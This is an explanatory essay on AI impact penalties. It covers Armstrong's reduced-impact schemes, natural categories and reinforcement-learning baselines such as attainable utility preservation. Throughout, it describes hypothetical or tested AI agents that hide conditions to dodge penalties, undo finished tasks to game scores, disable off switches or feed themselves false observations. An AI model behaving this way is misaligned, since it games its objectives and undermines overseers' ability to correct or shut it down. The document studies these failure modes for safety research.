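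Armstrong's *The president didn't die* (2015), which looks at the problem more generally, suggests what this might look like. He supposes that an AI behaves safely if the US president dies on a certain 1 April, and asks how to make it behave safely if the president lives. One option is for the AI to assume the death whatever the evidence. It would then take every sighting of the president as proof of a conspiracy, and the longer it failed to uncover the conspiracy, the more powerful it would think the conspirators were. If it saw proof that no one could fake, it would conclude that the laws of physics are wrong.

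Daniel Dewey suggested letting the AI keep accurate beliefs and switching the one fact just before each prediction. In Armstrong's counterexample, the vice president is a warmonger, so the president's death would make nuclear war inevitable. Predicting as if the president were dead, the AI walks around an intact Paris, sees an army barracks, and starts digging for its remains under rubble that isn't there.

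Effective disbelief doesn't avoid this. A robot with a fixed score in worlds with Bob knows that Bob is there, but it plans only for the remote possibility that what it sees is a hoax or a sensor fault, so it acts like a robot that believes in the hoax. The original version, in which ¬Y means that noise has scrambled Bob's signal, is a little more robust, because Alice can watch Bob work without contradicting ¬Y. But it doesn't help when robots aim the laser by hand, because there is no signal to scramble.

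### A device that checks whether Bob is on

Alice could also build a robot that gives the right x-coordinate if Bob is off and does something else, perhaps something terrible, if Bob is on. *High impact from low impact* already mentions this flaw. R covers only the worlds where Bob is off, and the robot is harmless in those worlds, so R is as low as it would be for a robot that always gives the right coordinate.

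The robot doesn't need to check whether Bob is on. In the story of the president, an AI that launches a coup whenever the vice president takes over behaves just like an AI that launches a coup on 2 April, if the president dies on 1 April. If the president lives, only the second AI overthrows a harmless government. Similarly, a robot ordered to start copying itself the day after the asteroid is due will almost never do so if Bob is off.

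Nothing in Alice's score rewards this. But nothing discourages it either, and a designer who is relying on the penalty has no other protection.

Armstrong's proposed fix was to penalise Alice if its output reveals the hidden condition. The idea comes from *Restrictions that are hard to hack* (2015), where a parent tells a child to play quietly and says "I'll be checking up on you!" The child knows that the parent will check only at midnight. A child who is quiet all evening reveals nothing about when the check happens, but one who is noisy except for two minutes around midnight reveals it almost exactly.

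Alice would lose score if a hypothetical smarter AI could work out, from everything Alice sends out, that the condition is Bob's absence. A robot with a branch for "if Bob is on" would fail this test. A robot that passes should behave the same way whether Bob is on or off. Since Alice can't foresee every situation the robot will meet, Armstrong hoped it would have to be safe in general.

The robot with orders for the day after the strike is a harder case, because its program contains no reference to Bob. An observer may or may not wonder why anyone would write orders for a day the robot probably won't see. Armstrong later noted that the method doesn't seem to work as stated. His example is a rule that all paperclips must contain gold. An AI could follow it by requiring the paperclips to have a certain commercial value, or by leaving the iron unpurified so that a few gold atoms remain. Both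 approaches hide the rule but lead to very different factories. Alice can also hide a condition by doing something so drastic that it would make sense under any condition, such as blowing up the planet.

### Concepts that change when Bob comes on

Armstrong and Levinstein considered having Alice pass on concepts instead of instructions. She would work out what low impact means when Bob is off, in terms like "don't take over the world", and give those concepts to a robot that then acts in a world where Bob may be on. One difficulty they saw was that the robot might conclude that low impact rules out giving the right coordinate, since doing so has an enormous impact when Bob is on. They thought designers could handle this, for instance by taking the announcement of a successful deflection as given.

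The other difficulty is that a concept like "if Bob is off, nothing happens; if Bob is on, a nuclear war starts" perfectly fits every low-impact world without Bob. People would reject it as artificial, but Armstrong and Levinstein found no easy way to say why.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised the same problem about ordinary learning. Call an object "grue" if it is green and someone has already observed it, or if it is blue and nobody has. Every emerald anyone has seen is green, so it is also grue. According to *Goodman's new riddle of induction*, a thousand green emeralds therefore seem to be equally good evidence that the next one will be green and that it will be blue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014) concludes that learning from experience requires distinguishing concepts that people can project onto new cases from those they can't.

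*Green emeralds, grue diamonds* (2015) explains why "grue" can't be dismissed just for being two concepts joined by an "if". In a simplified form of Armstrong's version, "grue" means green by day and blue by night, and "bleen" means the opposite. Someone who starts from grue and bleen can define green as "grue by day and bleen by night", which makes green the concept with the "if". Which concept is natural depends on the world. On Armstrong's imaginary planet, several green suns always shine and a blue sun rises and sets, so a diamond looks blue when the blue sun is up and green when it isn't, and "grue" is a useful everyday word.

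*Grue, bleen and natural categories* (2015) tries to turn this into a test. In our world, people can find out whether something is green without knowing the time. So Armstrong asks how evidence e affects a concept Z and a condition D, here daytime, and looks at

log [ P(D and Z | e) × P(not D and not Z | e) / ( P(D and not Z | e) × P(not D and Z | e) ) ]

Z is natural if this number stays the same whatever the evidence. Suppose an object is equally likely to be green or blue, and it is equally likely to be day or night. The number is 0 for both "green" and "grue". Then someone looks at the object in a lit basement and becomes 90% sure that it is green. The number stays at 0 for "green" but rises to log 81, or about 4.4, for "grue", because evidence that the object is green supports "grue" if it is day and counts against it if it is night. If D is Bob being on, the same test separates "nuclear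 war", which is natural, from "nuclear war if Bob is on, peace if he is off", which is not.

Real evidence is never that clean, so every concept shows some variation, and Armstrong saw no principled way to decide how much to allow. He also warned that a powerful AI could change which concepts are natural by smashing clocks and hiding things in boxes until the artificial concept was easier to observe.

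### The scheme with robots again

Armstrong's *Presidents, asteroids, natural categories, and reduced impact* (2015) combines these pieces. Alice and Bob now each design a robot whose goal may use only natural concepts, and turning on the other AI must not make any of those concepts more than 100 times as likely or less than a hundredth as likely. Meeting a robot that Bob built is extremely unlikely if Bob is off, so it breaks the limit, and Alice's robot can't have a goal that depends on it. The asteroid strike is within the limit because, in this version, the right aim makes it only about ten times less likely.

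A commenter saw a contradiction in the design, because aiming correctly is harmless only because the other AI is off, yet the AI doing the aiming isn't allowed to use that fact. Armstrong agreed that aiming correctly and having a low impact conflict once both AIs are on, and said the construction was an attempt to preserve both anyway.

The discussion then turned to the limit of a factor of 100, which would not protect against nuclear war because it would let a one in a thousand chance become one in ten. One suggestion was to lower the limit to 2 and exempt the announcement that the asteroid had missed. That might work better, but it brings back an exemption, which Armstrong had split the task to avoid. The post ends with doubt about whether the idea is sound. Armstrong was still researching how to extend concepts to changed situations when he appeared on AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with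 Stuart Armstrong* (2022).

### What makes a coordinate correct

Even without robots, someone has to define "the correct x-coordinate" for Alice. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI safety researcher, raised this problem when Armstrong (2017) posted *Paper on reduced impact ideas*. If people already have a mathematical model of the laser and the asteroid, she argued, they can ask a safe oracle that only does mathematics. If they want the AI to work out the physics, a "correct" coordinate might be one that affects the world through a mechanism nobody intended.

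For instance, some x-value might trigger a fault in the laser's controls, but only when a valid y-value arrives with it. If Alice's goal accepts any x that would stop the asteroid when paired with the right y, that value could qualify. The penalty would miss the fault, because it hardly ever occurs when Bob is off.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Paper on reduced impact ideas* replied that the asteroid only illustrates how two uncoordinated AIs can minimise impact, and that nobody is proposing to deflect asteroids this way. That is fair, but Kosoy's objection applies to any task where the AI knows more about the mechanism than the people who define success.

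### Backups that hide each other's impact

Two AIs can also produce a large impact that neither is penalized for, even if nobody intends it. Yudkowsky describes this problem and credits Armstrong with noticing it first. Suppose two AIs share a task, and if one does nothing, the other will do all of it. Each compares its plan with doing nothing, finds that the result would be nearly the same, and concludes that it has almost no impact, although together they could have an enormous one.

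The problem here comes from counting the other AI as on, whereas Alice and Bob's scheme relies on counting it as off. The table uses the asteroid numbers for both arrangements.

| Arrangement | Alice's R if the comparison has Bob on | Alice's R if the comparison has Bob off | Change made by both AIs together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each AI supplies one coordinate | 0.97 | 0.001 | 0.97 |
| Either AI would supply both coordinates alone | 0 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

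Measuring Alice's impact as if Bob were off reveals her impact when Bob is her backup, but misses it when the task needs both of them. Designers could measure her impact with Bob on and with Bob off, then penalize her for the larger value, which would catch both cases. That would also stop Alice and Bob from deflecting the asteroid, so they would need an exemption again.

In Yudkowsky's other version, an AI builds its own backup during one task. On the next task, each of the two treats its own actions as making no difference because the other exists. Comparing against a world where the first AI was never switched on, which would have no backup, would catch this, but a baseline that resets with each task would not. Counting the AI's effects across all its tasks closes that gap, but Yudkowsky points out that it also gives the AI a reason to influence its programmers to set lower-impact tasks.

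## Exempting everything that follows from the finished task

The exemptions so far all need a special arrangement, such as a gas that can type the same message, a stand-in adviser or a second AI. A simpler rule, which needs none of these, removes the penalty for anything that follows from the task once the AI has finished it. If a cure lengthens people's lives, the extra years carry no penalty, so the AI gains nothing by cancelling them.

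Yudkowsky thought this rule allowed too much, though his examples show why some exemption might be needed. In one, people ask an AI to paint all cars pink with as little other impact as possible. Owners will notice the new colour, and whoever gave the instruction presumably wants them to, so the penalty shouldn't give the AI a reason to tamper with anyone's eyesight. In another, an AI carries out one step of a plan to stop a hostile AI from consuming the galaxy, which has an enormous impact. Without an exemption, the AI might carry out the step in a way that made the plan less likely to work.

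But suppose the AI paints the cars with pink nanomachines that keep copying themselves after covering the cars and end up eating bystanders. The task is finished once the cars are pink, and the deaths follow from that, so the simple rule exempts them along with the owners' surprise.

If a rule treats these two effects alike, it either exempts the deaths or penalises the AI when owners notice, which rewards it for deceiving them. If it treats them differently, it needs a way to tell them apart. The obvious difference is that people are happy with one and horrified by the other, but designers turned to impact penalties because they could not write down everything that would horrify people.

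### Drawing the finished task on a causal graph

For tasks with a definite goal state, Lindner and colleagues suggest formalizing the rule with a causal graph, a diagram with arrows running from causes to effects. The task's consequences are the points that the goal's arrows lead to. The agent must not undo these, but it may undo its other effects.

With a fine enough graph, the rule separates the two effects of the pink paint without any judgement of good and bad. If the goal is "the car looks pink" and the graph has a separate point for the material on the car, then the colour causes the owner's surprise, and the material causes the copying, which would happen even if the machines were grey. No arrow runs from the colour to the copying, so the rule does not exempt the copying. If the designers instead write the goal as "the car has a pink coating", the material is part of the goal, and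 the rule exempts everything the machines do.

An AI with a use for the copying could get around the finer graph too. It could build machines that start copying themselves only when a sensor detects that the car is pink, so that the copying follows from the colour.

In other tasks the harm follows from the goal without any trick. Yudkowsky's example is an AI that shuts down a nuclear power plant and causes a release of radioactivity. Suppose the cooling pumps run on the plant's own electricity. Turning the plant off stops the pumps, so the fuel overheats and radioactivity escapes. The release is a consequence of the plant being off, so even a very detailed graph would exempt it.

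### What most ways of doing the task share

Yudkowsky's candidate way out is to look at other ways of doing the same task. Most ways of painting a car pink lead to people seeing that it is pink, and very few lead to self-copying machines. He doesn't give a formula, but one way to write the rule is

exempt consequence c if s(c) ≥ θ

where s(c) is the share of the ways of doing the task that lead to c, and θ (the Greek letter theta) is a threshold. If θ is barely above zero, the rule exempts almost anything that could follow from the task, which is the simple rule again. If θ is 100%, it exempts only the consequences that no way of doing the task avoids. "Most ways" puts θ at about 50%.

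Suppose there are 1,000 ways to paint a car pink. People notice in 900 of them, the AI hides the change in the other 100, and only one of the 1,000 uses replicating machines. With θ at 50%, the rule correctly exempts people noticing the change and penalises the use of replicating machines, without anyone having to tell the AI that it is bad for the machines to consume bystanders.

The rule does worse on the nuclear plant. Suppose there are 1,000 ways to turn the plant off, and 950 of them release some radioactivity, because a clean shutdown takes many careful steps. The release is then typical, so the rule exempts it, and the AI may choose whichever shutdown is easiest. Yudkowsky would want a low-impact AI to err on the side of preventing a release.

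A related rule, which penalises the AI for departing from the typical result, would do even more harm here. A clean shutdown is unusual, so the AI would lose score for containing the radioactivity. Designers could penalise only departures in the bad direction, but then they would have to specify which direction is bad.

Adjusting θ does not fix the rule, because with these figures θ has to be 90% or lower to exempt the noticing and above 95% to penalise the release. Designers could choose a different θ for each task, but they would first have to know which effects they wanted to exempt.

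### Counting the ways

The shares also depend on what counts as one way of doing the task. Suppose shops sell 10,000 pink paints and vinyl wraps, and a nanomachine coating has 20 on-off settings that affect neither its colour nor how it copies itself. The coating then has 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible designs. The table shows three ways to count, with θ at 50%.

| Method of counting | Share of ways that lead to copying | Does the rule exempt the copying? |
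|---|---|---|
| Paint, wrap and machines count as one way each | 33% | No |
| Every product and every design counts as one way | 99% | Yes |
| Each way counts in proportion to how often people use it | 0% | No |

Nothing in the rule favours one way of counting methods over another. If the AI does the counting, it can make almost any method look typical by dividing it into a million variants.

Whether the rule exempts a consequence also depends on how the consequence is described. "Machines eat the bystanders" is true of few ways of painting a car, but "something near the car changes" is true of all of them. If the designers list only the vaguer description, the rule also exempts machines eating the bystanders. This resembles the problem with Goodman's "grue", since the rule works only with natural descriptions, and there is no agreed test for which descriptions are natural.

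Counting by what people actually do is the easiest method to defend. It means asking how the task would have come about without the AI, which is close to the baseline in Armstrong and Levinstein's exemption for an announced success. It also handles the nuclear plant case, provided operators normally shut plants down without a release. But it exempts any harm that people usually cause when they do the task themselves, and it can't be applied to tasks nobody has done, which are the kind people would most want a powerful AI for.

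### Five consequences to sort

Yudkowsky lists consequences he would want an impact measure to treat as small or large. The table shows how the two exemptions handle them.

| Consequence | Penalty wanted | Exempt everything that follows | Exempt what most ways share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients notice that a cancer cure worked, hospital incomes fall and the population grows | Small | Right | Mostly right |
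| Owners gasp at their pink cars | Small | Right | Right |
| A clever use of an AI makes a hostile AI less likely to consume the galaxies | Small | Right | Unclear |
| A plant shutdown releases radioactivity | Large | Wrong | Depends on the counting |
| Pink nanomachines eat bystanders | Large | Wrong | Depends on the counting |

Exempting everything that follows from the finished task gets the first three items on this list right only because it penalises none of the five, so having no impact penalty would do equally well.

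The "most ways" rule is more selective, but it has trouble even with harmless effects. Hospital incomes fall if the cure is a cheap pill and may rise if it requires a month on a ward. If about half of the possible cures are pills, whether the rule exempts the lost income depends on a detail unrelated to safety. Saving the galaxies depends on what people do with the finished work. If the AI's step is to design a computer chip, most ways of doing that don't save any galaxies unless the count includes only cases where people go on to carry out their plan.

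### Effects that the agent could have avoided

Several researchers have asked instead whether an effect was necessary. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* suggests that designers who set a task may really mean that the agent should do it "but avoid side effects to the extent possible". Krakovna similarly defines a side effect as an unnecessary impact. In the formula, this test sets θ at 100%, so the rule exempts an effect only if the agent could not have done the task without it.

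The necessity test gives the right result for the two disasters. Ordinary pink paint exists, so the copying was avoidable, and the release was avoidable too if even one clean shutdown is possible. But the test fails on the owners' surprise, as it did on the longer lives after a cancer cure, because the AI could have prevented the surprise, so it doesn't count as necessary.

*Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) studies this problem in planning programs, which search for a series of actions that makes certain facts true. It defines a side effect as a fact outside the goal that differs from the start once the plan has run. One of its criteria accepts a plan if no other plan has fewer side effects. Suppose a program has to make a car pink, and the other facts it tracks are "the owner knows", "the neighbour knows", "a sheet covers the car" and "machines are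 loose". Painting the car openly changes two of these facts, using the machines changes three, and painting it secretly under a sheet changes one. The criterion rejects the machines, but it also rejects painting openly in favour of painting under the sheet.

Another weakness is that the definition covers only facts that hold when the plan ends. If the machines wait an hour before they start copying, the plan can finish with few side effects, and the criterion effectively exempts whatever happens afterwards. *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, which uses a similar definition, notes that its definition does not distinguish harmful side effects from harmless ones. It also warns that a program with an inaccurate model of the world may not predict its plan's side effects.

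Klassen and colleagues therefore define negative side effects separately, by how a plan affects the agency of others who share the environment. This definition handles the pink car example much better, because seeing a pink car doesn't limit what anyone can do, while being eaten does. But someone has to choose which people and goals the program considers.

Krakovna's later paper, *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), discourages side effects by rewarding the agent for keeping possible the tasks people might set next. Replicating machines would make many of those tasks impossible. The paper suggests using human feedback to learn which tasks are likely, so human preferences could shape the reward through the choice of tasks. Without such a choice, keeping it possible to surprise an owner with a pink car might count as much as preserving a river.

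*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) presents a set of test environments for side effects. It says that a full account of an agent's effects would need theories of causality and moral responsibility. Instead of attempting one, it uses a measure that makes sense in its own environments.

Necessity also depends on how demanding the goal is. *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (2024) describes a hypothetical web agent that, asked to book a flight, signs its user up for a new credit card to get a better deal. The card is avoidable if the task is just to book a flight, but it may be necessary if the task is to get the lowest possible fare, and the rule would then exempt it. In either case, most users would want the agent to ask first.

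### Whether an exemption can do without values

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, has argued that an impact measure can't be useful if it takes no account of human values. Krakovna said on AXRP (2021) that she pretty much agreed. It is hard to make a measure objective, safe and useful at the same time. Suppose an AI can gain at most 1 point from its goal and loses 2 points for taking any action. This penalty involves no human values and prevents every disaster the AI might cause by acting, but the AI never does anything.

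Krakovna illustrated the problem with an example from Armstrong, in which a robot knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. People don't mind if the water is ordinary, but they might if it is special in some way. The robot can't tell how much the spill matters without knowing something about what people want. Krakovna wasn't sure how much she liked this example, and special water may differ physically from the water in the pool.

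Suppose one woman has her car painted pink to advertise her shop, and another has the same model painted the same pink to surprise her husband. The first wants people to notice at once, while the second doesn't want her husband to notice too early. The finished task is the same in both cases, and so is the way it leads people to notice. A rule based only on the task and its physical consequences must therefore treat both cases alike and get at least one wrong, so the exemption has to depend on what the person wanted.

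This doesn't prove that a value-free penalty is impossible, since a rule might ignore small disappointments, such as a spoiled surprise, and still prevent every catastrophe. Shah's claim remains unproven, and one defender of impact measures warned that researchers had struggled partly because they believed such claims too readily. But the nuclear plant example shows that the problem can also involve serious effects.

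Krakovna doesn't think it is very important to keep human preferences out of the penalty. Designers could build them into the variables it measures or the weights on the options it protects. She acknowledged the objection that an AI that has to learn people's preferences anyway might as well learn all of their values. She tentatively answered that a separate penalty might still make the AI's objective easier for people to interpret.

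### Knowing the good effects better than the bad ones

Armstrong and Levinstein recommended exemptions because designers know more about the benefits they want than about the harms they fear. On this view, an exemption requires value judgements, but only about one task. People who ask for pink cars can say that owners may notice, without having to mention nanomachines, radioactivity or anything else that could go wrong.

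The rest of the penalty can then remain crude, and it should cover any effect that nobody thought about. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* gives a reason to expect this to be right on average: the present state of the world may reflect human preferences, so an unplanned disruption is more likely to make things worse than better. However, the penalty also gives the AI less reason to produce unexpected benefits. For example, the AI running Lindner and colleagues' chemical plant might discover how to capture carbon dioxide at no extra cost, but an ordinary impact penalty would discourage it from doing so.

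Yudkowsky suggests something similar for cases where only a few good effects need permission. Designers could exempt those effects and have the AI minimise all its others. I think this reply is convincing for small, familiar tasks, but an incomplete exemption can be dangerous when a powerful AI works on a larger one. Suppose the designers of an AI that cures cancer exempt longer lives but forget to exempt the hospitals' lost income. The AI could then reduce its penalty by making other people ill to restore that income.

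Some tasks have good effects that nobody can foresee. Filan gave Krakovna the example of an AI that invents the internet, which people then use for many other things. Those uses are the point of the invention, but no designer could have listed them beforehand.

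## Task effects in reinforcement learning and the incentive to undo them

Designers can also exempt a task's consequences without listing them, by choosing a baseline in which the task is already finished. The agent then isn't penalized for the task's later consequences, even unforeseen ones. Researchers have studied this mostly in reinforcement learning, where an agent acts one step at a time.

Krakovna and colleagues subtract the penalty from the agent's reward at each step:

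r − β × d(s, s′)

Here r and β correspond to u and μ, s is the current state of the world, s′ is the baseline state, and d measures how far apart s and s′ are.

The simplest baseline is the agent's starting state, but using it penalises changes that the agent did not cause. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a simulated restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. The agent only had to reach a certain square, which it could do without touching the sushi. Under two of the three penalties they tried, the agent took the sushi off the belt to stop the customer from eating it.

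The initial inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to interfere. This baseline is the closest equivalent in reinforcement learning to Armstrong and Levinstein's comparison with a world where the AI was never turned on.

### Rescuing a vase and putting it back

Krakovna and colleagues then replaced the sushi with a vase that breaks if it reaches the end of the belt. The agent earned 50 points for taking it off the belt, and each attempt lasted 20 steps.

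The agent collects this reward once but can incur a penalty on every step. Suppose, for illustration, that it loses 2 points for each step on which the vase's situation differs from the baseline, where the vase breaks. If the agent rescues the vase at the start and then stops, it is penalized for 19 steps and ends with 50 − 38 = 12 points. If it puts the vase back on the belt and the vase soon breaks, it might be penalized for only 3 steps and end with 44 points, gaining 32 points by undoing the task it was given.

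Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli introduced the stepwise inaction baseline in *Conservative Agency* (2019) to remove this incentive. At each step, the penalty compares the outcome of the agent's action with the outcome of doing nothing at that step. Both outcomes include the effects of everything the agent did earlier. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it off the belt, so an agent that stops receives no further penalty.

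A penalty based only on the next step would miss delayed harm. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact one step later, and after that it will break no matter what the agent does. Researchers therefore usually add inaction rollouts. The agent predicts what would happen if it did nothing further, starting from the state after its action and from the state after doing nothing, and the penalty compares the two predictions. The vase breaks only in the first, so the agent is penalized for dropping it.

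With rollouts, the agent is penalised once for taking the vase off the belt, because the vase survives in one prediction and breaks in the other. If the penalty is 10 points, the agent has 40 left. Putting the vase back would incur another 10-point penalty, so the agent doesn't do it. The stepwise baseline therefore still penalises the task effect when the agent causes it, but exempts it afterwards.

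### When people want the agent to clean up

In *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, Krakovna, posting as Vika (2020), argues that this exemption covers too much. Suppose an agent must open the front door of a house to go to the shop. In the version in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, the wind will then knock over a vase inside unless the agent closes the door behind it.

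When the agent opens the door, the stepwise baseline penalises it for the broken vase, because the rollout predicts that the wind will break it. After that, the vase will break if the agent does nothing, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door. If the penalty counts changes in either direction, closing the door adds to the penalty, because it saves a vase that would otherwise have broken.

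The table applies the invented numbers to both tasks, on the assumption that reaching the shop also earns 50 points and that the penalty counts only the vase and the door.

| What the agent does | Do people want this? | Score with the initial baseline | Score with the stepwise baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescues the vase and stops | Yes | 12 | 40 |
| Rescues the vase and puts it back | No | 44 | 30 |
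| Goes to the shop and leaves the door open | No | 12 | 40 |
| Goes to the shop and closes the door | Yes | 44 | 30 |

The two tasks get identical scores because in both the agent causes an effect that it can then cancel. The only difference is that people want the vase rescued and don't want the door open, and neither baseline contains that information. For both tasks, the initial baseline rewards offsetting and the stepwise baseline discourages it, so each baseline gets one task wrong.

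In Krakovna's other, more serious example, an agent has to drive along a straight road to a destination. Once the agent accelerates, the car keeps its speed unless the agent brakes. Further along, a pedestrian is crossing at a red light. The stepwise baseline penalises the predicted death when the agent accelerates, whether or not it later brakes. After that, hitting the pedestrian is the default outcome.

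No weight on the penalty fixes this. The agent incurs the same penalty for accelerating whether it then brakes or drives on. Braking also loses time and may incur a further penalty, so driving on always scores at least as well. A higher weight can only lead the agent not to drive at all.

Armstrong commented that the example shows why a penalty must take account of what things mean, since killing a pedestrian is bad but scaring a pigeon off the road is fine. Krakovna replied that d could handle that difference, because a death closes off more options than a startled pigeon does. Her objection was that the baseline gives the agent no reason to prevent either effect after setting it in motion.

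Doing nothing can also be a poor baseline when the agent has done nothing wrong. If a car is on a winding road and the driver does nothing, it crashes. Krakovna and colleagues point out that an agent driving the car would therefore not be penalized for spilling coffee in it, since the crash in the baseline would spill the coffee anyway. Lindner and colleagues add that the initial baseline has the same problem if the agent takes over a car that is already moving. A policy of following the road would be a better baseline, but designers would have to define a suitable policy for each kind of task. In the discussion of Krakovna's post, Turner suggested training a simpler policy to represent what normally happens and comparing the agent with it.

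### Counting what the agent could still achieve

A penalty also needs a measure of distance. Turner and colleagues measure how much an action changes the agent's ability to achieve other goals, and call their method attainable utility preservation. They give the agent a set of extra goals that it never has to pursue. For each extra goal i, Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward it could expect if it took action a in state s and then pursued only that goal. Writing ∅ for doing nothing, the penalty is

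PENALTY(s, a) = the sum over all i of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

and the agent's reward is

R(s, a) − λ × PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

R is the task reward, λ is the weight on the penalty, and SCALE(s) is the sum of the Qᵢ(s, ∅), the total value the agent could achieve on the extra goals after doing nothing for one step. A factory robot that breaks expensive equipment is penalized because it loses the ability to make many products. It is also penalized for gaining abilities, for example by disabling its off switch.

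The extra goals need not reflect anything people care about. Turner and colleagues generated them at random, and in one of their tests five were enough to prevent the side effect. They argue that this works because the ability to achieve one goal usually goes with the ability to achieve many others.

The method does not exempt the task itself from the penalty. In the simulations, an attempt ends when the agent reaches its goal, and after that it can achieve none of the extra goals. Finishing therefore incurs the full penalty, λ, and earns a reward of 1. An agent with λ above 1 never finishes, so the designers have to keep this weight low enough for the reward to offset the penalty.

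Turner and colleagues tested the method in five small grid worlds. The agent could move in four directions or do nothing, and it had up to 20 steps. It earned 1 point for completing the task. The researchers deducted 2 points if it caused a particular side effect, but the agent never saw this deduction. They used 30 random extra goals and set λ at 0.67. The agents in the table planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the world.

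| Penalty | Don't wedge a crate in a corner | Don't bump into a person | Don't disable the off switch | Don't put a rescued vase back | Don't block a pallet on its way to a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stepwise baseline, gains and losses | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Initial inaction baseline, gains and losses | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Starting-state baseline, gains and losses | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
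| Stepwise baseline, losses only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |

An ordinary learning agent failed the first three tests but left the rescued vase alone, because it had no penalty to reduce. The agent penalised only for losses disabled its off switch because staying on increased its abilities.

The off-switch test also showed why rollouts matter. Another agent, which learned by trial and error and looked only one step ahead, also disabled the switch. In a simplified version of this test, the only extra goal is to stay switched on. Disabling the switch now raises the value of that goal to 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the agent's discount factor for future rewards. If the agent does nothing now, it can still disable the switch at the next step, so the value is only 1 lower and the penalty is 1. With the researchers' γ of 0.996, comparing the agent with one that has been shut down would give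 a penalty of 250.

Krakovna and colleagues got similar results on the conveyor belt. They averaged each result over 20 runs and scaled it so that 1 meant the best behaviour and 0 the undesired behaviour. Every penalty with the stepwise baseline performed well, while most with the initial baseline scored 0. The clear exceptions were penalties that counted only irreversible losses. Because the agent could put the vase back at any time, taking it off the belt incurred no penalty, so the agent had nothing to offset.

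Neither set of tests included a task like the one with the door, where a good agent has to cancel an effect it caused on the way to its goal. The stepwise baseline's perfect record is therefore not evidence about the loophole.

### Penalties that cannot be offset

In 2018, Turner proposed an earlier version of attainable utility preservation and proved that an agent cannot lower its penalty by undoing what it has done. The agent keeps a running total of its penalties, and each penalty is a sum of absolute values, which cannot be negative, so no later action can reduce the total. Putting the vase back would only add a second penalty to the first.

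The proof covers only actions that follow the effect. An agent could still prepare for a penalty, for example by first making sure that people won't react strongly to its plan. It could also delay an effect until after the period the penalty covers. Turner described an agent that builds a device to feed itself false observations that make its extra goals seem as achievable as before.

His remedy was a rule he called intent verification. He thought that each of these tricks includes at least one action that does not help with the task. If the task can earn at most 1 point, designers can subtract 1.01 points for any action that does not make the task more achievable than doing nothing would. The agent then has no reason to take such an action.

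The rule depends on how finely the designers divide behaviour into actions. If "go to the store and buy food" counts as a single action, an agent can hide a trick inside it. For such cases, Turner suggested allowing only the actions that an agent without the penalty would choose, and stopping when the plan's impact became too large. He expected some version of this to work but did not prove it.

Intent verification would also prevent offsetting that people want. Closing the front door does not bring the agent closer to the shop. Braking at the red light delays the car's arrival, whereas doing nothing would keep it moving. Both actions would incur a 1.01-point penalty, so the rule would make the problem with the door and the pedestrian worse.

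### Two ways to protect the finished task

Krakovna's post proposes going back to the initial baseline and finding another way to protect the rescued vase. Under the initial baseline, the agent closes the door and stops at the red light.

One way to remove the incentive to undo the task is to reward every state in which the task stays done. In the invented example, the 50 points for rescuing the vase could be spread over 19 steps, so the agent earns about 2.6 points for each step the vase is off the belt. An agent that put the vase back would lose about 2.6 points per step to avoid a penalty of 2. Krakovna considers it reasonable to rely on the reward for this, since it concerns what the agent should do, but listing every good consequence is still difficult.

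One of Lindner and colleagues' three objections is that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also make the agent ignore harm that comes with the finished state. Suppose the vase stays safe only while the agent jams the belt. Jamming it spoils the food on the belt and adds 0.5 to the penalty at each step, but the agent still gains about 0.1 per step by keeping it jammed.

Some tasks also have no finished state to reward. For example, a robot that sorts parcels all day receives a small reward for each parcel.

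Finally, an agent that keeps receiving reward after finishing its task has a reason to avoid being switched off. An impact penalty might counteract this. When Krakovna and colleagues tested the initial baseline, agents left their off switch alone if the penalty counted gains in ability as well as losses. But those agents received a single reward for reaching a goal, and agents that keep receiving reward would have more to lose.

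Krakovna's second proposal is for designers who can't write such a reward. They keep the one-time reward and restart the initial baseline whenever the agent earns it. From the moment of the rescue, the penalty compares the world with what would happen if the agent did nothing from then on. The vase is safe in both cases, so the agent has no reason to put it back. Opening the front door earns no reward, so the baseline doesn't restart. On the way to the shop, it is still a house with a closed door and an intact vase, so the agent closes the door.

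This works only if rewards are rare and mark real completion. Designers often add small rewards for progress to help an agent learn. If they gave the agent a point for getting out of the house, the baseline would restart with the door open and the wind about to break the vase. The parcel robot's baseline would restart after every parcel, so the method would behave much like the stepwise baseline. Krakovna notes that the designers would still need inaction rollouts at each restart and at the end of the task, to catch harm that has not happened yet.

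The initial baseline is also harder to use with standard learning methods, because they assume that the reward depends only on the current situation, and this baseline also depends on how much time has passed. The stepwise baseline needs only the previous state. Krakovna suggests comparing the current state with one picked at random from the world where the agent did nothing, or calculating a single penalty at the start by comparing the agent's whole plan with inaction. The second option requires a complete model of the environment.

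Lindner and colleagues want an agent to close the door and leave the rescued vase alone. They conclude that no existing baseline achieves both and that offsetting is still unsolved.

Five years later, Overman and Bayati allowed other scores in place of attainable utilities, but they still compared each action with one chosen baseline action. Raising their adjustable weight each time the wind broke a vase would eventually make the agent stay at home, but would not give it a reason to close the door when it went out.

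### Tests of the initial baseline

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* recommends the initial baseline because of the door example. On its own, the method's reward for keeping future tasks possible would encourage the agent to take the sushi away from the customer, since some future task might involve sushi. To prevent this, the method adds a hypothetical second agent that starts the future task from the world where the first agent did nothing. The first agent gets credit for the future task only when both agents have completed it, so it gains nothing by preserving options that would have disappeared anyway.

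The researchers tested this in the sushi restaurant and four other grid worlds. One had a vase on the shortest path to the goal, another had a box that the agent could push into a corner, and the last two had several boxes between the agent and some coins. They considered ten possible future tasks at a time.

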